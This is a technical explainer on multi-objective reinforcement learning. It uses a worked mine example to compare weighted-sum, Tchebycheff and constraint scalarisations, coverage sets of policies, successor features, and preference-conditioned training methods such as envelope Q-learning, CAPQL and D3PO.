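| Return vector | Weighted sum, weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weighted sum, weights (0.7, 0.3) | Largest weighted shortfall, weights (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0) | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| (7, 3) | 5 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| B = (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
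| C = (0, 10) | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Higher is better for the sums, and lower is better for the shortfall. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted sum selects A, while the Tchebycheff rule selects (7, 3), where the two weighted shortfalls are equal, at 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. No other return vector matches or beats this, because keeping both weighted shortfalls at or below 2.1 requires at least 7 of copper and at least 3 of zinc, and the two can't total more than 10.

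In their proof, Qiu and colleagues choose such weights by making each one inversely proportional to the shortfall at the desired point. For (7, 3), the shortfalls are 3 and 7, so the weights are 1/3 and 1/7, which rescale to 0.7 and 0.3. The rule also works when the owner has to stay at one site. With equal weights, B's largest weighted shortfall is 3, while A and C each have 5, so the rule picks B, which no weighted sum could pick.

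Qiu and colleagues prove that this coverage holds in general, for both deterministic and stochastic policies. Every Pareto-optimal policy minimises the largest weighted shortfall for some positive weights, and those weights can be chosen so that all the minimisers have the same return vector. Other weights may produce a policy that is only *weakly* Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy beats it on every objective. For example, if the only options were (7, 3) and (7, 2), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give both a score of 2.7, because the weighted copper shortfall is the larger one for both. Roijers and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny multiple of the summed shortfalls, and a smoothed version of the rule also removes them.

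Minimising the largest weighted shortfall is a harder optimisation problem than maximising a weighted sum, partly because the scores for individual steps don't add up to the score for the whole run. Roijers and colleagues give an example with an ideal point of (3, 3), equal weights and no discounting. An agent that earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0) has no shortfall in total. But if the designer scores each step separately, each has a largest weighted shortfall of 1.5, for a total of 3. Standard algorithms rely on adding up scores step by step, so they cannot use this rule directly as a reward. The maximum also has a kink wherever the objective with the largest weighted shortfall changes, and Chen and colleagues note that this slows down gradient methods.

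Qiu and colleagues avoid the kink with an algorithm that repeatedly changes the weights in an ordinary weighted sum. Each round, it raises the weight on the objective with the largest weighted shortfall, then finds the best policy for the new sum. At the mine, too many rounds of A increase the zinc shortfall, which raises the weight on zinc until C becomes the better choice. The weights settle near the tie, and the algorithm uses A in about 70 per cent of rounds and C in about 30. It outputs a policy chosen at random from all the rounds, which gives an average return close to (7, 3).

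The algorithm also trains an extra policy for each objective to estimate the ideal point. The number of episodes it needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many episodes. This scaling is also typical of learning with a single reward. A second version explores the environment once and can then compute a policy for any preference without collecting more data. Its bound on exploration is larger by a factor of roughly the square of the episode length, so it is mainly useful when there are many preferences. Both versions produce stochastic policies, and Qiu and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic ones as an open problem.

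Simpler algorithms may not achieve the coverage that the theorem guarantees. In the Deep Sea Treasure experiment, Shah and Jeewa trained agents with the Tchebycheff rule and found three of the ten treasures, compared with two for the weighted sum. Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and learns many undominated policies in one run, found nine. In a second environment, where the agent collects three kinds of object, the Tchebycheff rule did worse than the weighted sum, with a hypervolume of 49 against 71. Their agents applied the rule separately in each state to estimates of future returns, ignoring what they had already collected. The theorem concerns policies that minimise the shortfall of the whole return, so these results do not contradict it.

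### Constraints and priorities

An owner may find it more natural to set a minimum. If the mine has a contract for 3 tonnes of zinc, the owner can ask for as much copper as possible while meeting it, and the answer is again (7, 3). Changing the units doesn't affect this answer, since the threshold changes along with the measurements. However, the owner has to know roughly what is feasible, because no policy at this mine satisfies a minimum of 12.

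The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the constraint with a price. The agent maximises

J₁ + m (J₂ − 3)

where J₁ is copper, J₂ is zinc, and m ≥ 0 is called the *multiplier*. The constant −3m makes no difference to which policy is best, so this is a weighted sum with weights proportional to 1 and m. When m is below 1, A is best and violates the constraint. When it is above 1, C is best and produces far more zinc than the contract requires. At m = 1, all the mixtures tie, and the constraint picks out (7, 3). The multiplier is also the exchange rate at that point, as raising the minimum from 3 to 4 would cost exactly 1 tonne of copper.

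A learning algorithm can find the multiplier by raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it when there is zinc to spare. For this reason, Ambadkar and colleagues argue that C-MORL, which first trains policies on fixed weights and then improves one objective subject to constraints on the others, is in practice linear scalarisation with weights that change during training. This is true of each update, but the constraint also determines when to change the weights and which of the tied policies to accept.

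The equivalence between constraints and weights does not hold for deterministic, memoryless policies. If the owner has to stay at one site and needs at least 3 tonnes of zinc, B is the best choice because it yields 4 tonnes of copper and C yields none. But no multiplier makes B the best policy, for the same reason that no weight does. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) uses constraints to find policies like B. It sets a target for every objective and solves a constrained problem whose solution is a Pareto-optimal policy that meets all the targets, if one exists. At the mine, targets of (3, 3) would lead to B.

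An agent that may randomise needs to do so very little. Roijers and colleagues report a result by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with M constraints, the agent needs at most M random choices, all within a finite opening period. Luo and Pappas show that for any scalarisation that rewards improvement on every objective, an optimal policy is a mixture of no more deterministic policies than there are objectives.

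A *strict priority order* is more extreme than a constraint. The agent first maximises the most important objective, then uses the second only to choose among policies that tie on the first. If copper comes first, the mine gets A, and no amount of zinc could compensate for losing a gram of copper. A weighted sum can lead to the same choice if the first objective has a large enough weight relative to the second. If the options were (10, 0) and (9.9, 8), copper would need more than 80 times the weight of zinc. In a finite problem, some ratio of weights always gives the same choice, because the polytope has finitely many corners. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result on strict priorities, which is about ranking all policies, not only choosing the best.

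With infinitely many states or actions, the set of possible returns can have a curved edge, and a Pareto-optimal point on it may not maximize any weighted sum whose weights are all positive. Suppose the set is a quarter of a disc, containing every pair of non-negative returns with x² + y² ≤ 1. The point (1, 0) is Pareto optimal, but any positive weight on y moves the best point up the curve. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) uses a general theorem that covers such cases. By this theorem, any Pareto-optimal point in a convex set is a solution to a short sequence of weighted sums, each maximized over the points that tied for best on the one before. For (1, 0), a single sum with all the weight on x is enough, because no other point in the set has x = 1.

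## How many policies does a full range of preferences need?

If a problem has finitely many states and actions, a finite set of policies includes an optimal policy for every linear preference. An algorithm can find this set with a limited number of ordinary training runs. The set may be too large to be practical, but an agent that can combine its policies often needs to train far fewer.

### How the optimal value depends on the weights

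Suppose the mine's site B is richer than before and yields 0.6 tonnes of each mineral a day. With γ at 0.9, staying at one site now gives A = (10, 0), B = (6, 6) or C = (0, 10). If copper has weight w and zinc has weight 1 − w, A is worth 10w, B is worth 6 whatever the weights, and C is worth 10(1 − w). A mixture of sites is worth an average of these numbers, so it never beats the best of them. The optimal value is therefore

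V*(w) = max{10w, 6, 10(1 − w)}

As w rises from 0 to 1, this value falls from 10 to 6 at w = 0.4, stays at 6 until w = 0.6, and then rises back to 10. C is best below 0.4, B between 0.4 and 0.6, and A above 0.6.

Other finite problems have curves of the same kind. The weighted return of each policy is a straight line in w, and the optimal value is the highest of these lines at each point. Only deterministic, memoryless policies matter, since one of them is optimal for any fixed weights, and there are finitely many. A problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ of them, or about a million. The maximum of finitely many straight lines is *piecewise linear* (made of straight segments) and *convex* (it only bends upwards). Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) prove both properties for the value of every state and any number of objectives in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement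 Learning*.

A, B and C therefore form a convex coverage set, because for every w one of them attains V*(w). Hayes and colleagues distinguish this set from the *convex hull*, which contains every policy that is optimal for some weights. The hull is infinite here because every mixture of A and B is optimal at w = 0.6, but a coverage set can leave out these mixtures.

A complete library can't leave out any of the three sites, since each is the only optimal choice for some weights. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) proves the general version for problems of fixed length. If weights can be positive or negative, the smallest complete library has one policy for each corner of the polytope of possible returns, and randomisation doesn't reduce the number. If weights are non-negative, only the corners on the Pareto front are needed.

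At each switch, the agent's behaviour jumps but the optimal value does not:

| Copper weight | Best site | Copper | Zinc | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.61 | A | 10 | 0 | 6.1 |

An owner whose true weight is 0.59 but who enters 0.61 gets A, which is worth 5.9 to them instead of 6. The loss is small if the weighted sum describes the owner's interests exactly. But if the sum only approximates them, and the owner also runs a smelter that needs some zinc every week, losing all the zinc could be expensive.

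Park and colleagues show that the lowest point of the curve equals the best return that a policy can guarantee on the worst-served objective, which is 6 here. With the old site B, the lowest point was 5, at equal weights, where A, C and all their mixtures tied. Park and colleagues break such ties by adding a bonus for randomness, which pushes the agent towards the even mixture.

### Finding the set with few training runs

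Training on a grid of weights can miss a policy that is optimal only between two grid points, so it can't guarantee a complete set. In their survey, Roijers and colleagues wrote that finitely many single-objective runs might be enough to guarantee one, but that this would be a nontrivial result. Roijers and others soon provided such a method, called *Optimistic Linear Support*.

The algorithm first trains a policy for each objective alone. It then works out, for every w, the value of the best policy it has stored. This curve has a kink wherever the best stored policy changes, and the weights at a kink are called *corner weights*. The algorithm next trains at the corner weight where a new policy could bring the largest improvement. At the mine, it needs five runs:

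| Run | Copper weight | Best stored value | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | A, worth 10 |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | C, worth 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | B, worth 6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6 | 6.8 | No improvement |
| 5 | 0.4 | 6 | 6.8 | No improvement |

The upper bounds come from earlier runs. The first two runs show that no policy yields more than 10 of either mineral, so the best return vector these limits allow is (10, 10), which would be worth 10 at equal weights. Run 3 shows that copper and zinc can't total more than 12, so the best vector allowed at w = 0.6 is (10, 2), worth 6.8.

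Finding B removes the kink at 0.5 and creates two new ones, at 0.4 and 0.6. Once the algorithm has tested those, it can stop. Between neighbouring kinks the stored value is a straight line. The optimal value matches that line at both ends and is convex, so it can't rise above it in between. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) uses a general version of this argument, Cheng's 1988 theorem that the largest possible improvement is always at a corner weight. An owner willing to lose up to 0.8 could therefore have stopped after run 3.

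### Combining stored policies

*Transfer learning* raises a similar question, because an agent that has learned some tasks should be able to use them for new ones. Suppose that all the tasks share the same dynamics and that each reward is a weighted sum of the same features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The vector φ describes what happened in a step, such as how much copper and zinc the mine produced, and the weights w define the task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define the *successor features* of a policy πᵢ as the expected discounted sum of these features when the agent takes action a in state s and follows πᵢ from then on:

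ψᵢ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, πᵢ]

The agent can learn ψᵢ as it would learn a value function, with features in place of rewards. The value of that action under any new weights is then simply

Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a) · w

so the agent can evaluate all its old policies on a new task without running them again. *Generalised policy improvement* uses these values to choose actions:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

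At each step, the agent scores every action by the best result it could get from taking that action once and then following one of its stored policies. It then takes the action with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues prove that, from every state, the resulting policy does at least as well on the new task as any stored policy.

The agent can also do better than all of its stored policies. Suppose the mine's owner has stored only A and C and now weights the objectives equally. A day at A is worth 0.5, and following A from the next day on is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, for a total of 5. A day at B followed by A is worth 0.6 + 4.5 = 5.1, so the agent goes to B. It faces the same choice every day, so it stays at B and earns 6 in total. The same calculation gives the best site for every other w, so two stored policies cover all preferences. Yang's minimum of three still applies if the agent can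 only run policies as stored. The mine is an easy case, though, because today's choice of site doesn't affect tomorrow's options.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building where the rewards for three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, across 250 tasks. Their agent earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8.

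### Which policies to store

Barreto and colleagues left open which tasks the agent should learn first. Alegre and colleagues answer this by showing that the problem is equivalent to multi-objective learning. If we treat each feature as an objective, ψᵢ is the vector of expected returns and the task weights are a preference. A set of policies that contains an optimal one for every task is then a convex coverage set, which Optimistic Linear Support can build. The equivalence is exact for non-negative weights. A task that penalises a feature needs a second feature with the opposite sign. Yang uses a similar conversion, which doubles the number of objectives.

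Alegre and colleagues prove that if the stored policies form a convex coverage set, generalised policy improvement is optimal for every linear preference. This follows easily, because one of the stored policies is already optimal and the combination is never worse than the best of them. Their bound for an incomplete set is more informative:

loss ≤ min{ε, (2 / (1 − γ)) · φ_max · D}

Here ε is the largest loss from just picking the best stored policy, φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and D is how far a preference can be from the nearest one the agent has trained on. For the mine with only A and C stored, ε is 1, because the best stored policy at equal weights is worth 5 and B is worth 6. The second term is 20 × 1 × 0.71, or about 14, which is more than any policy at the mine is worth. The bound is therefore 1, while the actual loss is 0. With γ at 0.99, the factor of 20 becomes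 200, so the distance term is useful only when the trained preferences are very close together.

The experiments show much larger savings than the bound suggests. Alegre and colleagues used a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which each of the ten treasures is optimal for some weights, whereas only two were in Shah and Jeewa's version. After three training runs, combining the three stored policies gave optimal behaviour for every preference, although the stored set wasn't complete until run 13.

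Alegre and colleagues also compared their method with one that always trains next on the preference whose best stored policy has the lowest value. In a four-room building with three kinds of object, this alternative was ahead for the first five runs and then stopped improving. On a simulated arm with four targets, Alegre and colleagues' method solved the problem in five runs, and neither the alternative nor random task selection had matched it after fifteen. The alternative did have the higher hypervolume on the arm for the first six runs. Its policies were more diverse, but this didn't give it a higher average return across preferences.

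### How fast the number grows

Even with only two objectives, a complete set of policies can be impractically large. Suppose a driver weighs time against fuel, and the best route changes as the weight on fuel rises. *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (2018) proves that on some road maps with n junctions and no crossing roads, the number of changes grows as n to a power proportional to log n. This is faster than any fixed power of n, though slower than 2ⁿ. The proof enlarges a small map in about log n steps, each of which greatly increases the number of changes.

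Many problems are much easier. According to *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025), if a network is built only by joining roads end to end or side by side, the best route changes fewer times than there are roads as preferences vary. The survey also covers sets of routes that include, for every preference, one within a chosen percentage of the best. For two objectives, an efficient algorithm can find such a set with at most twice as many routes as the smallest one. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a lower ratio unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

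The number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. In a variant of an example from Yang, an agent makes ten independent choices, each between two rewards that count towards different objectives, giving 20 objectives in total. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of choices is the only optimal one for some weights. Twenty choices would give 40 objectives and over a million policies. The number of corner weights can also grow exponentially, which makes Optimistic Linear Support slow even when each training run takes little compute.

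In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) tried to compute everything that any policy could achieve from each state. Even on a three-by-three grid with two features, the set of achievable returns from a single state had five corners, each optimal for a different reward. They warn that the full set can easily become impractical to work with, and their implementation does not scale to large environments.

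A long list of policies can still have a short description. In the example with 1,024 policies, the agent only has to pick the reward with the larger weight at each choice. A conditioned policy, like the one Kubo and colleagues train, could learn this rule.

Yang saves storage in another way, by having the agent commit only to a set of possible first actions before it learns the weights. In one example, a logistics terminal has four departure bays, and keeping two of them preserves the best outcome for every preference. In an extreme case, a single first action leads to exponentially many optimal plans. But the agent has to plan the rest of its route for each preference, which requires a model of the environment. Even checking whether a given set of first actions is good enough is computationally hard in general.

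### Getting by with fewer base policies

Generalised policy improvement applies the same weights in every state. The *option keyboard*, an extension of it, adds a *meta-policy* ω that can choose different weights in each state:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · ω(s, w)

*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car that should drive fast and keep to the right-hand lane. While that lane is occupied, the meta-policy uses a base policy for driving fast. It switches to one for keeping to the right-hand lane at step 10 and switches back at step 20.

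The algorithm starts with one base policy and trains the meta-policy on corner weights. It then checks whether any action would do better for a given preference than the one the keyboard chose. If so, the keyboard can't produce that action with its current base policies, and the algorithm trains a new base policy for that preference. It also deletes base policies that have become redundant. If the base-policy and meta-policy training both reach the optimum, the final keyboard is optimal for every linear preference and needs no more base policies than a convex coverage set. It may need as many if each preference leads down a separate corridor, because then the policies have no behavior in common.

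On Minecart, a standard benchmark with three features, the keyboard was close to optimal with two or three base policies. On a simulated arm with two, four, six and eight target positions, its lead over the 2022 method grew with the number of targets. Both methods had the same amount of experience per round, and the keyboard used half of its experience to train the meta-policy. A single network, which took the task weights as an input, represented all the base policies, so a smaller set reduced training more than storage.

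### Agents prepared for any reward

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes a *behavioural foundation model* as an agent that trains on reward-free data from one environment and can then produce approximately optimal policies for a broad family of rewards without further learning or planning. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) traces a prominent group of these methods to successor features. Other methods plan with a learned model of the environment, or learn to encode reward functions by training on many random ones.

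*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common version that trains three networks together. One produces state features φ(s), one predicts successor features, and one is a policy that takes a vector z as input and learns to maximise the reward φ(s) · z. When a user later supplies examples of states and their rewards, linear regression finds the z that fits them best, and the agent runs the policy for that z. The vector z works like a preference over objectives that the agent has learned for itself. Since z can vary continuously, the designer no longer has to decide how many policies to store.

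The policy's quality is limited by how well the regression fits the reward. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the learned features, the regression recovers it and the resulting policy is optimal. This result assumes the policy network has learned an optimal policy for every z.

### When the assumptions fail

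Suppose a customer pays 3 for a day's output from site A, 1 for site C, and 4 for site B, because it wants the two minerals together. A linear reward that matched the prices for A and C would value B at only 0.6 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.4. If the agent sees each site equally often, least squares gives weights of about 3.56 on copper and 1.56 on zinc. These predict 3.56 for A and 3.07 for B, so the agent goes to A and earns 3 a day instead of 4. Training more policies would not help, because the agent already has a policy for B but the fitted weights don't select it.

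Adding features can solve this. With a separate feature for every possible transition, any reward that depends only on the latest step is linear in the features. But a problem with 100 states and 4 actions would then have 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000 features, and the coverage set could become enormous.

The option keyboard can handle some non-linear rewards without extra features. It can represent the optimal policy if, in every state, that policy takes an action that some policy in the coverage set would take. Alegre and colleagues (2025) tested this on a grid where the agent had to collect every item of one type before any of the other. The keyboard learned the task, while a standard agent trained from scratch failed. They also proved that for some rewards whose weights vary from state to state, no set of base policies is enough.

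Errors in the successor features can also lead the agent to a worse choice. At the mine, B beat A by 5.1 to 5, so errors slightly above 0.05 in opposite directions could reverse the choice. If every estimated value is within ε of the truth, Barreto and colleagues guarantee only that the combined policy is at most 2ε / (1 − γ) worse than the best stored one. With ε at 0.05, that bound is 1 when γ is 0.9 and 10 when γ is 0.99. Alegre and colleagues (2025) argue that the option keyboard is more robust, because its meta-policy can learn weights that lead to the right action even when the underlying estimates are wrong.

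## How is one network trained to take the preference as an input?

Training has to make one network's actions suitable for every combination of state and preference, because a conditioned policy has no set of stored policies to choose from. Most methods use the same basic loop and differ mainly in their training targets and the preferences they train on.

### The training loop

At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a preference w at random, and the agent acts under it until the episode ends. After every step, the algorithm stores the state s, the action a, the reward vector r and the next state s′ in a *replay buffer*, a record of past experience. It periodically updates the critic and the actor using a random batch of steps from the buffer.

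The critic Q(s, a, w) has one output for each objective. Each output estimates the discounted total that the agent will collect on that objective if it takes action a now and then follows its policy for w. The target is the reward from the stored step plus the critic's own estimate for the next one:

y = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′, w)

Here a′ is an action that the policy picks in s′ under w, and Q̄ is an older copy of the critic, which keeps the target steady between updates. The critic's loss is the squared error, summed over the objectives k and averaged over the batch:

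L_critic = E[Σₖ (yₖ − Qₖ(s, a, w))²]

The actor then shifts probability towards actions with a high weighted value by minimising

L_actor = −E[w · Q(s, a, w)], with a drawn from π(· | s, w)

The actor and critic both take the preference w as an input, and w also provides the weights for combining the critic's outputs, Q, into one number. If there are only a few actions, the agent doesn't need an actor, because it can calculate w · Q for each action and choose the action with the highest result.

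The critic's outputs are unweighted, but it still needs w as an input because, as Ambadkar and colleagues explain, the preference determines how the agent will behave later, and so what it will collect. In the mine with the richer site B, staying at one site gives A = (10, 0), B = (6, 6) or C = (0, 10). If the copper weight is 0.9, the agent follows a day at A with more days at A, for a total of (10, 0). If the weights are equal, it returns to B the next day, and the same first action gives (1, 0) + 0.9 × (6, 6) = (6.4, 5.4), where 0.9 is the discount factor.

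Some methods don't have a separate output for each objective. *Momba* (2026) describes a critic that takes w as an input and learns the probability distribution of the weighted return, which is a single number, so it doesn't need to learn a joint distribution over all the objectives.

### Borrowing estimates from other preferences

Because the buffer keeps the rewards separate, a step the agent took under one preference can train the networks for another. In envelope Q-learning, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019, each update draws several new preferences and pairs each one with every stored step in the batch.

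The method also changes the target. Earlier conditioned networks looked for the best next action using only the critic's estimates for the current preference. Envelope Q-learning searches over preferences as well:

y = r + γ Q̄(s′, a*, w*), where a* and w* maximise w · Q̄(s′, a, w′) over all a and w′

Suppose the mine's network has already learned to choose B for a copper weight of 0.45, but its estimates at equal weights still assume a return to A every day. Its best estimate at equal weights is then for a day at B followed by A, worth 5.1. Its estimate for a copper weight of 0.45 is (6, 6), which is worth 6 at equal weights, so the envelope target uses (6, 6) instead. This is generalised policy improvement, except that the same network evaluated at other preferences replaces the stored policies.

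Yang and colleagues prove that applying this update exactly, for every state, action and preference, would shrink the largest error in weighted value by a factor of γ each time. In practice, the algorithm searches only the preferences in the current batch.

They found the squared error hard to minimise by itself, because the best return vector jumps between separate solutions as w changes. They therefore add a second loss that compares only weighted values:

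L = (1 − λ) E[‖y − Q(s, a, w)‖²] + λ E[|w · y − w · Q(s, a, w)|]

During training, λ rises slowly from 0 to 1. The first term brings the estimates close to real return vectors, and the second then improves their value under each preference.

One test is a tree with 64 leaves. Each leaf holds a fruit with different amounts of six nutrients, and each fruit is optimal for some preference. The envelope agent scored 0.987 out of 1 on a measure of how completely and accurately it recovered the leaves, while an agent trained with the earlier kind of target scored 0.914. Both did worse with 128 leaves. On a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, the envelope agent's average weighted return was 321, compared with 163 for the other agent, but results varied widely between the five runs.

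### Asking for a return

In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) train a network that takes as input the return vector the user wants and the number of steps in which to reach it, instead of weights.

The method turns past episodes into a classification problem. Imagine a submarine that takes three steps to reach a treasure worth 8 and loses 1 on a time objective at each step. Without discounting, the episode supplies three training examples:

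| Return still to come | Steps left | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| (8, −3) | 3 | The first action it took |
| (8, −2) | 2 | The second action |
| (8, −1) | 1 | The third action |

The network learns to predict the action a from the state s, the remaining steps h and the remaining return R by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −E[log π(a | s, h, R)]. After each step of an episode, the agent subtracts the reward it received from the requested return R and subtracts one from h.

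The agent can't improve by only copying its past episodes, so it has to explore. The algorithm picks an undominated return from its data, raises one objective by a random amount of up to one standard deviation, and gives the network the result as its target. The network often generalises well enough to get part of the way to the target, and the algorithm adds the new episode to the data. It discards episodes whose returns are dominated or crowded together, so that the remaining ones cover the whole front.

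This approach doesn't use a weighted sum, so it can find solutions on concave parts of the front. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten treasures on a concave front, it was the only one of three methods that found them all. A method that trained a separate policy for each weighting found only the two extremes. However, the user has to know roughly which returns are feasible. Random rewards can also mislead the network. If an action has an equal chance of giving a reward of 10 or 0, half of its training examples will label it as the correct way to get 10.

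### Smoothing the jumps with entropy

When a network takes the weights as input, its critic has to fit jumps in the best return. At the mine, for example, the best return jumps from (6, 6) to (10, 0) as the copper weight passes 0.6. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) argue in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that fitting such jumps makes training unstable.

Their algorithm, CAPQL, adds a bonus for randomness to every objective:

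r̃ = r + α H(π(· | s, w)) · (1, …, 1)

H is the *entropy* of the policy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the agent always takes the same one. The weights sum to 1, so the bonus adds αH to the weighted sum for every preference. The bonus also rounds off the flat edges of the set of possible returns. Lu and colleagues prove that every preference then has one best return vector, which varies continuously with the preference.

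At the mine, the best policy with this bonus chooses each site with probability proportional to exp(w · r / α), where r is the site's daily reward. The table shows the average returns, without the bonus itself:

| Copper weight | No bonus | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | (6, 6) | (7.1, 4.4) | (7.3, 3.6) |
| 0.61 | (10, 0) | (8.9, 1.6) | (7.7, 3.2) |

A larger α gives a gentler change but a worse policy. At a copper weight of 0.59, the return is worth 6 without the bonus, 5.97 with the small bonus and 5.82 with the large one. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern on a simulated hopping robot. Raising α made training faster and more consistent between runs, but final performance fell at the highest setting, 0.8.

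On four simulated robots, CAPQL earned higher average returns than envelope Q-learning and varied less between runs. The tests used only weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of equal weights. With two objectives, that would allow weights between about 0.29 and 0.71, which leaves out the most one-sided preferences.

### Continuity without the bias

Kubo and colleagues obtain continuity by changing the scalarisation. They use a smoothed form of the Tchebycheff rule, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point z:

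u(J, w) = −τ log Σₖ exp(wₖ (zₖ − Jₖ) / τ)

As τ approaches zero, this becomes minus the largest weighted shortfall. When τ is positive, every objective has some influence and the function has no kinks.

They prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, each preference whose weights are all positive has exactly one best return vector. This vector is Pareto optimal, although several policies may produce it. They also prove that every Pareto-optimal return vector is best for some such preference, and that if every weight is at least some fixed δ > 0, the best return vector changes by at most a constant times the change in the preference.

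The first result holds because a weighted sum can tie along a whole flat edge of the front, whereas under the smoothed rule with two objectives, points of equal value form a curve that touches the edge at a single point. In the mine example with τ = 0.1, moving the copper weight from 0.59 to 0.61 changes the return only from (6.6, 5.1) to (6.7, 4.9), and both points are on the front.

The smoothed rule changes what the weights mean, though. If an owner's utility is 0.9 times copper plus 0.1 times zinc, the best choice is A, worth 9. Entering those weights into the smoothed rule gives about 9.2 copper and 1.2 zinc, which is worth only 8.4 to that owner.

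Kubo and colleagues find the best policy by *mirror descent*, which improves the policy in small steps and measures the size of a step by how far the action probabilities move. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Calculate the current return vector J and find g, the rate at which u would rise with each objective. Objectives with a large weighted shortfall get a large entry in g.
2. Use g · r as an ordinary single reward.
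3. Find the policy that maximises this reward minus a penalty for departing from the previous policy. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical.

The third step has an exact solution,

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / α)

where Q is the value of the action in the penalised problem and α sets the strength of the penalty.

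Suppose the mine's owner chooses weights of 0.7 on copper and 0.3 on zinc, τ and α are both 1, and the agent starts by visiting each site a third of the time. Its return is (5.33, 5.33), so the weighted shortfalls are 3.27 and 1.4, and g is about (0.61, 0.04). A day is then worth 0.61 at A, 0.39 at B and 0.04 at C. After one update, the agent visits A 42 per cent of the time, B 34 per cent and C 24 per cent.

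As copper output rises, g shifts towards zinc. The process settles with about 44 per cent of days at A and the rest at B, for a return of about (7.8, 3.3). A and B are then equally valuable under g, so the agent has no reason to change the split. Without the penalty, the process could jump to a single site and back from one iteration to the next.

The error in u shrinks at least as fast as 1/k, where k is the number of iterations. CAPQL's bonus in effect penalizes differences from a uniformly random policy throughout training, so some bias remains. Here the penalty is for differences from the previous policy, so it fades as the policy settles. If the starting policy gives every action some probability and varies continuously with the preference, it keeps both properties after any number of exact updates.

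These proofs cover the tabular case, in which the algorithm stores a separate entry for every state and action. Kubo and colleagues leave the extension of the proofs to deep networks for future work. Their deep version uses the loop above with g in place of w in the actor's loss, and has to estimate the ideal point from data.

They tested it on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, training each method for two million steps with eight random seeds. The table gives each method's average rank among the six, where 1 is best. Expected utility is the average weighted return over many preferences.

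| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| Smoothed rule, uniform comparison policy | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 |

Mirror descent clearly leads in hypervolume, but its confidence interval for expected utility overlaps with those of all five other methods. It therefore covers the front better, while its benefit to a user with a linear preference is uncertain. On eight further tasks with continuous actions, Kubo and colleagues used only the simpler variant in the second row because the full update is hard to run stably there. That variant tied for the best hypervolume rank among the methods that do not learn a model of the environment.

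### Combining objectives late

A network's output can be continuous in the preference and still be useless, because a network that ignores the preference also meets that condition. Ambadkar and colleagues' algorithm, D3PO, addresses this kind of collapse and also changes the point at which training combines the objectives.

D3PO builds on Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that learns only from fresh experience. For each action, the algorithm calculates an *advantage* A, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. It also tracks the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive to push ρ much beyond 1. D3PO applies this limit to each objective i separately:

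Lᵢ = E[min(ρ Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)]

where clip keeps ρ between the two bounds. Only then does it form the weighted sum Σ wᵢ Lᵢ.

Suppose an action has advantages of +1 on speed and −0.9 on battery, with equal weights and ε = 0.2. A method that combines the objectives before clipping gets a single advantage of 0.05, so it raises the action's probability until ρ reaches 1.2 and has no effect beyond that. D3PO behaves the same way up to 1.2. If other updates then raise ρ to 1.3, D3PO's speed term no longer has any effect, but its battery term still lowers the probability.

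The order of operations thus matters only once the limit takes effect, or if the algorithm also rescales the advantages of each objective, as D3PO does. Ambadkar and colleagues report that combining first cancels up to 65 per cent of the total size of the advantages. That figure alone doesn't show that combining first loses anything useful, because an action that helps speed and hurts battery almost equally is worth little to an owner who weights them equally. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they removed only late weighting and performance fell considerably.

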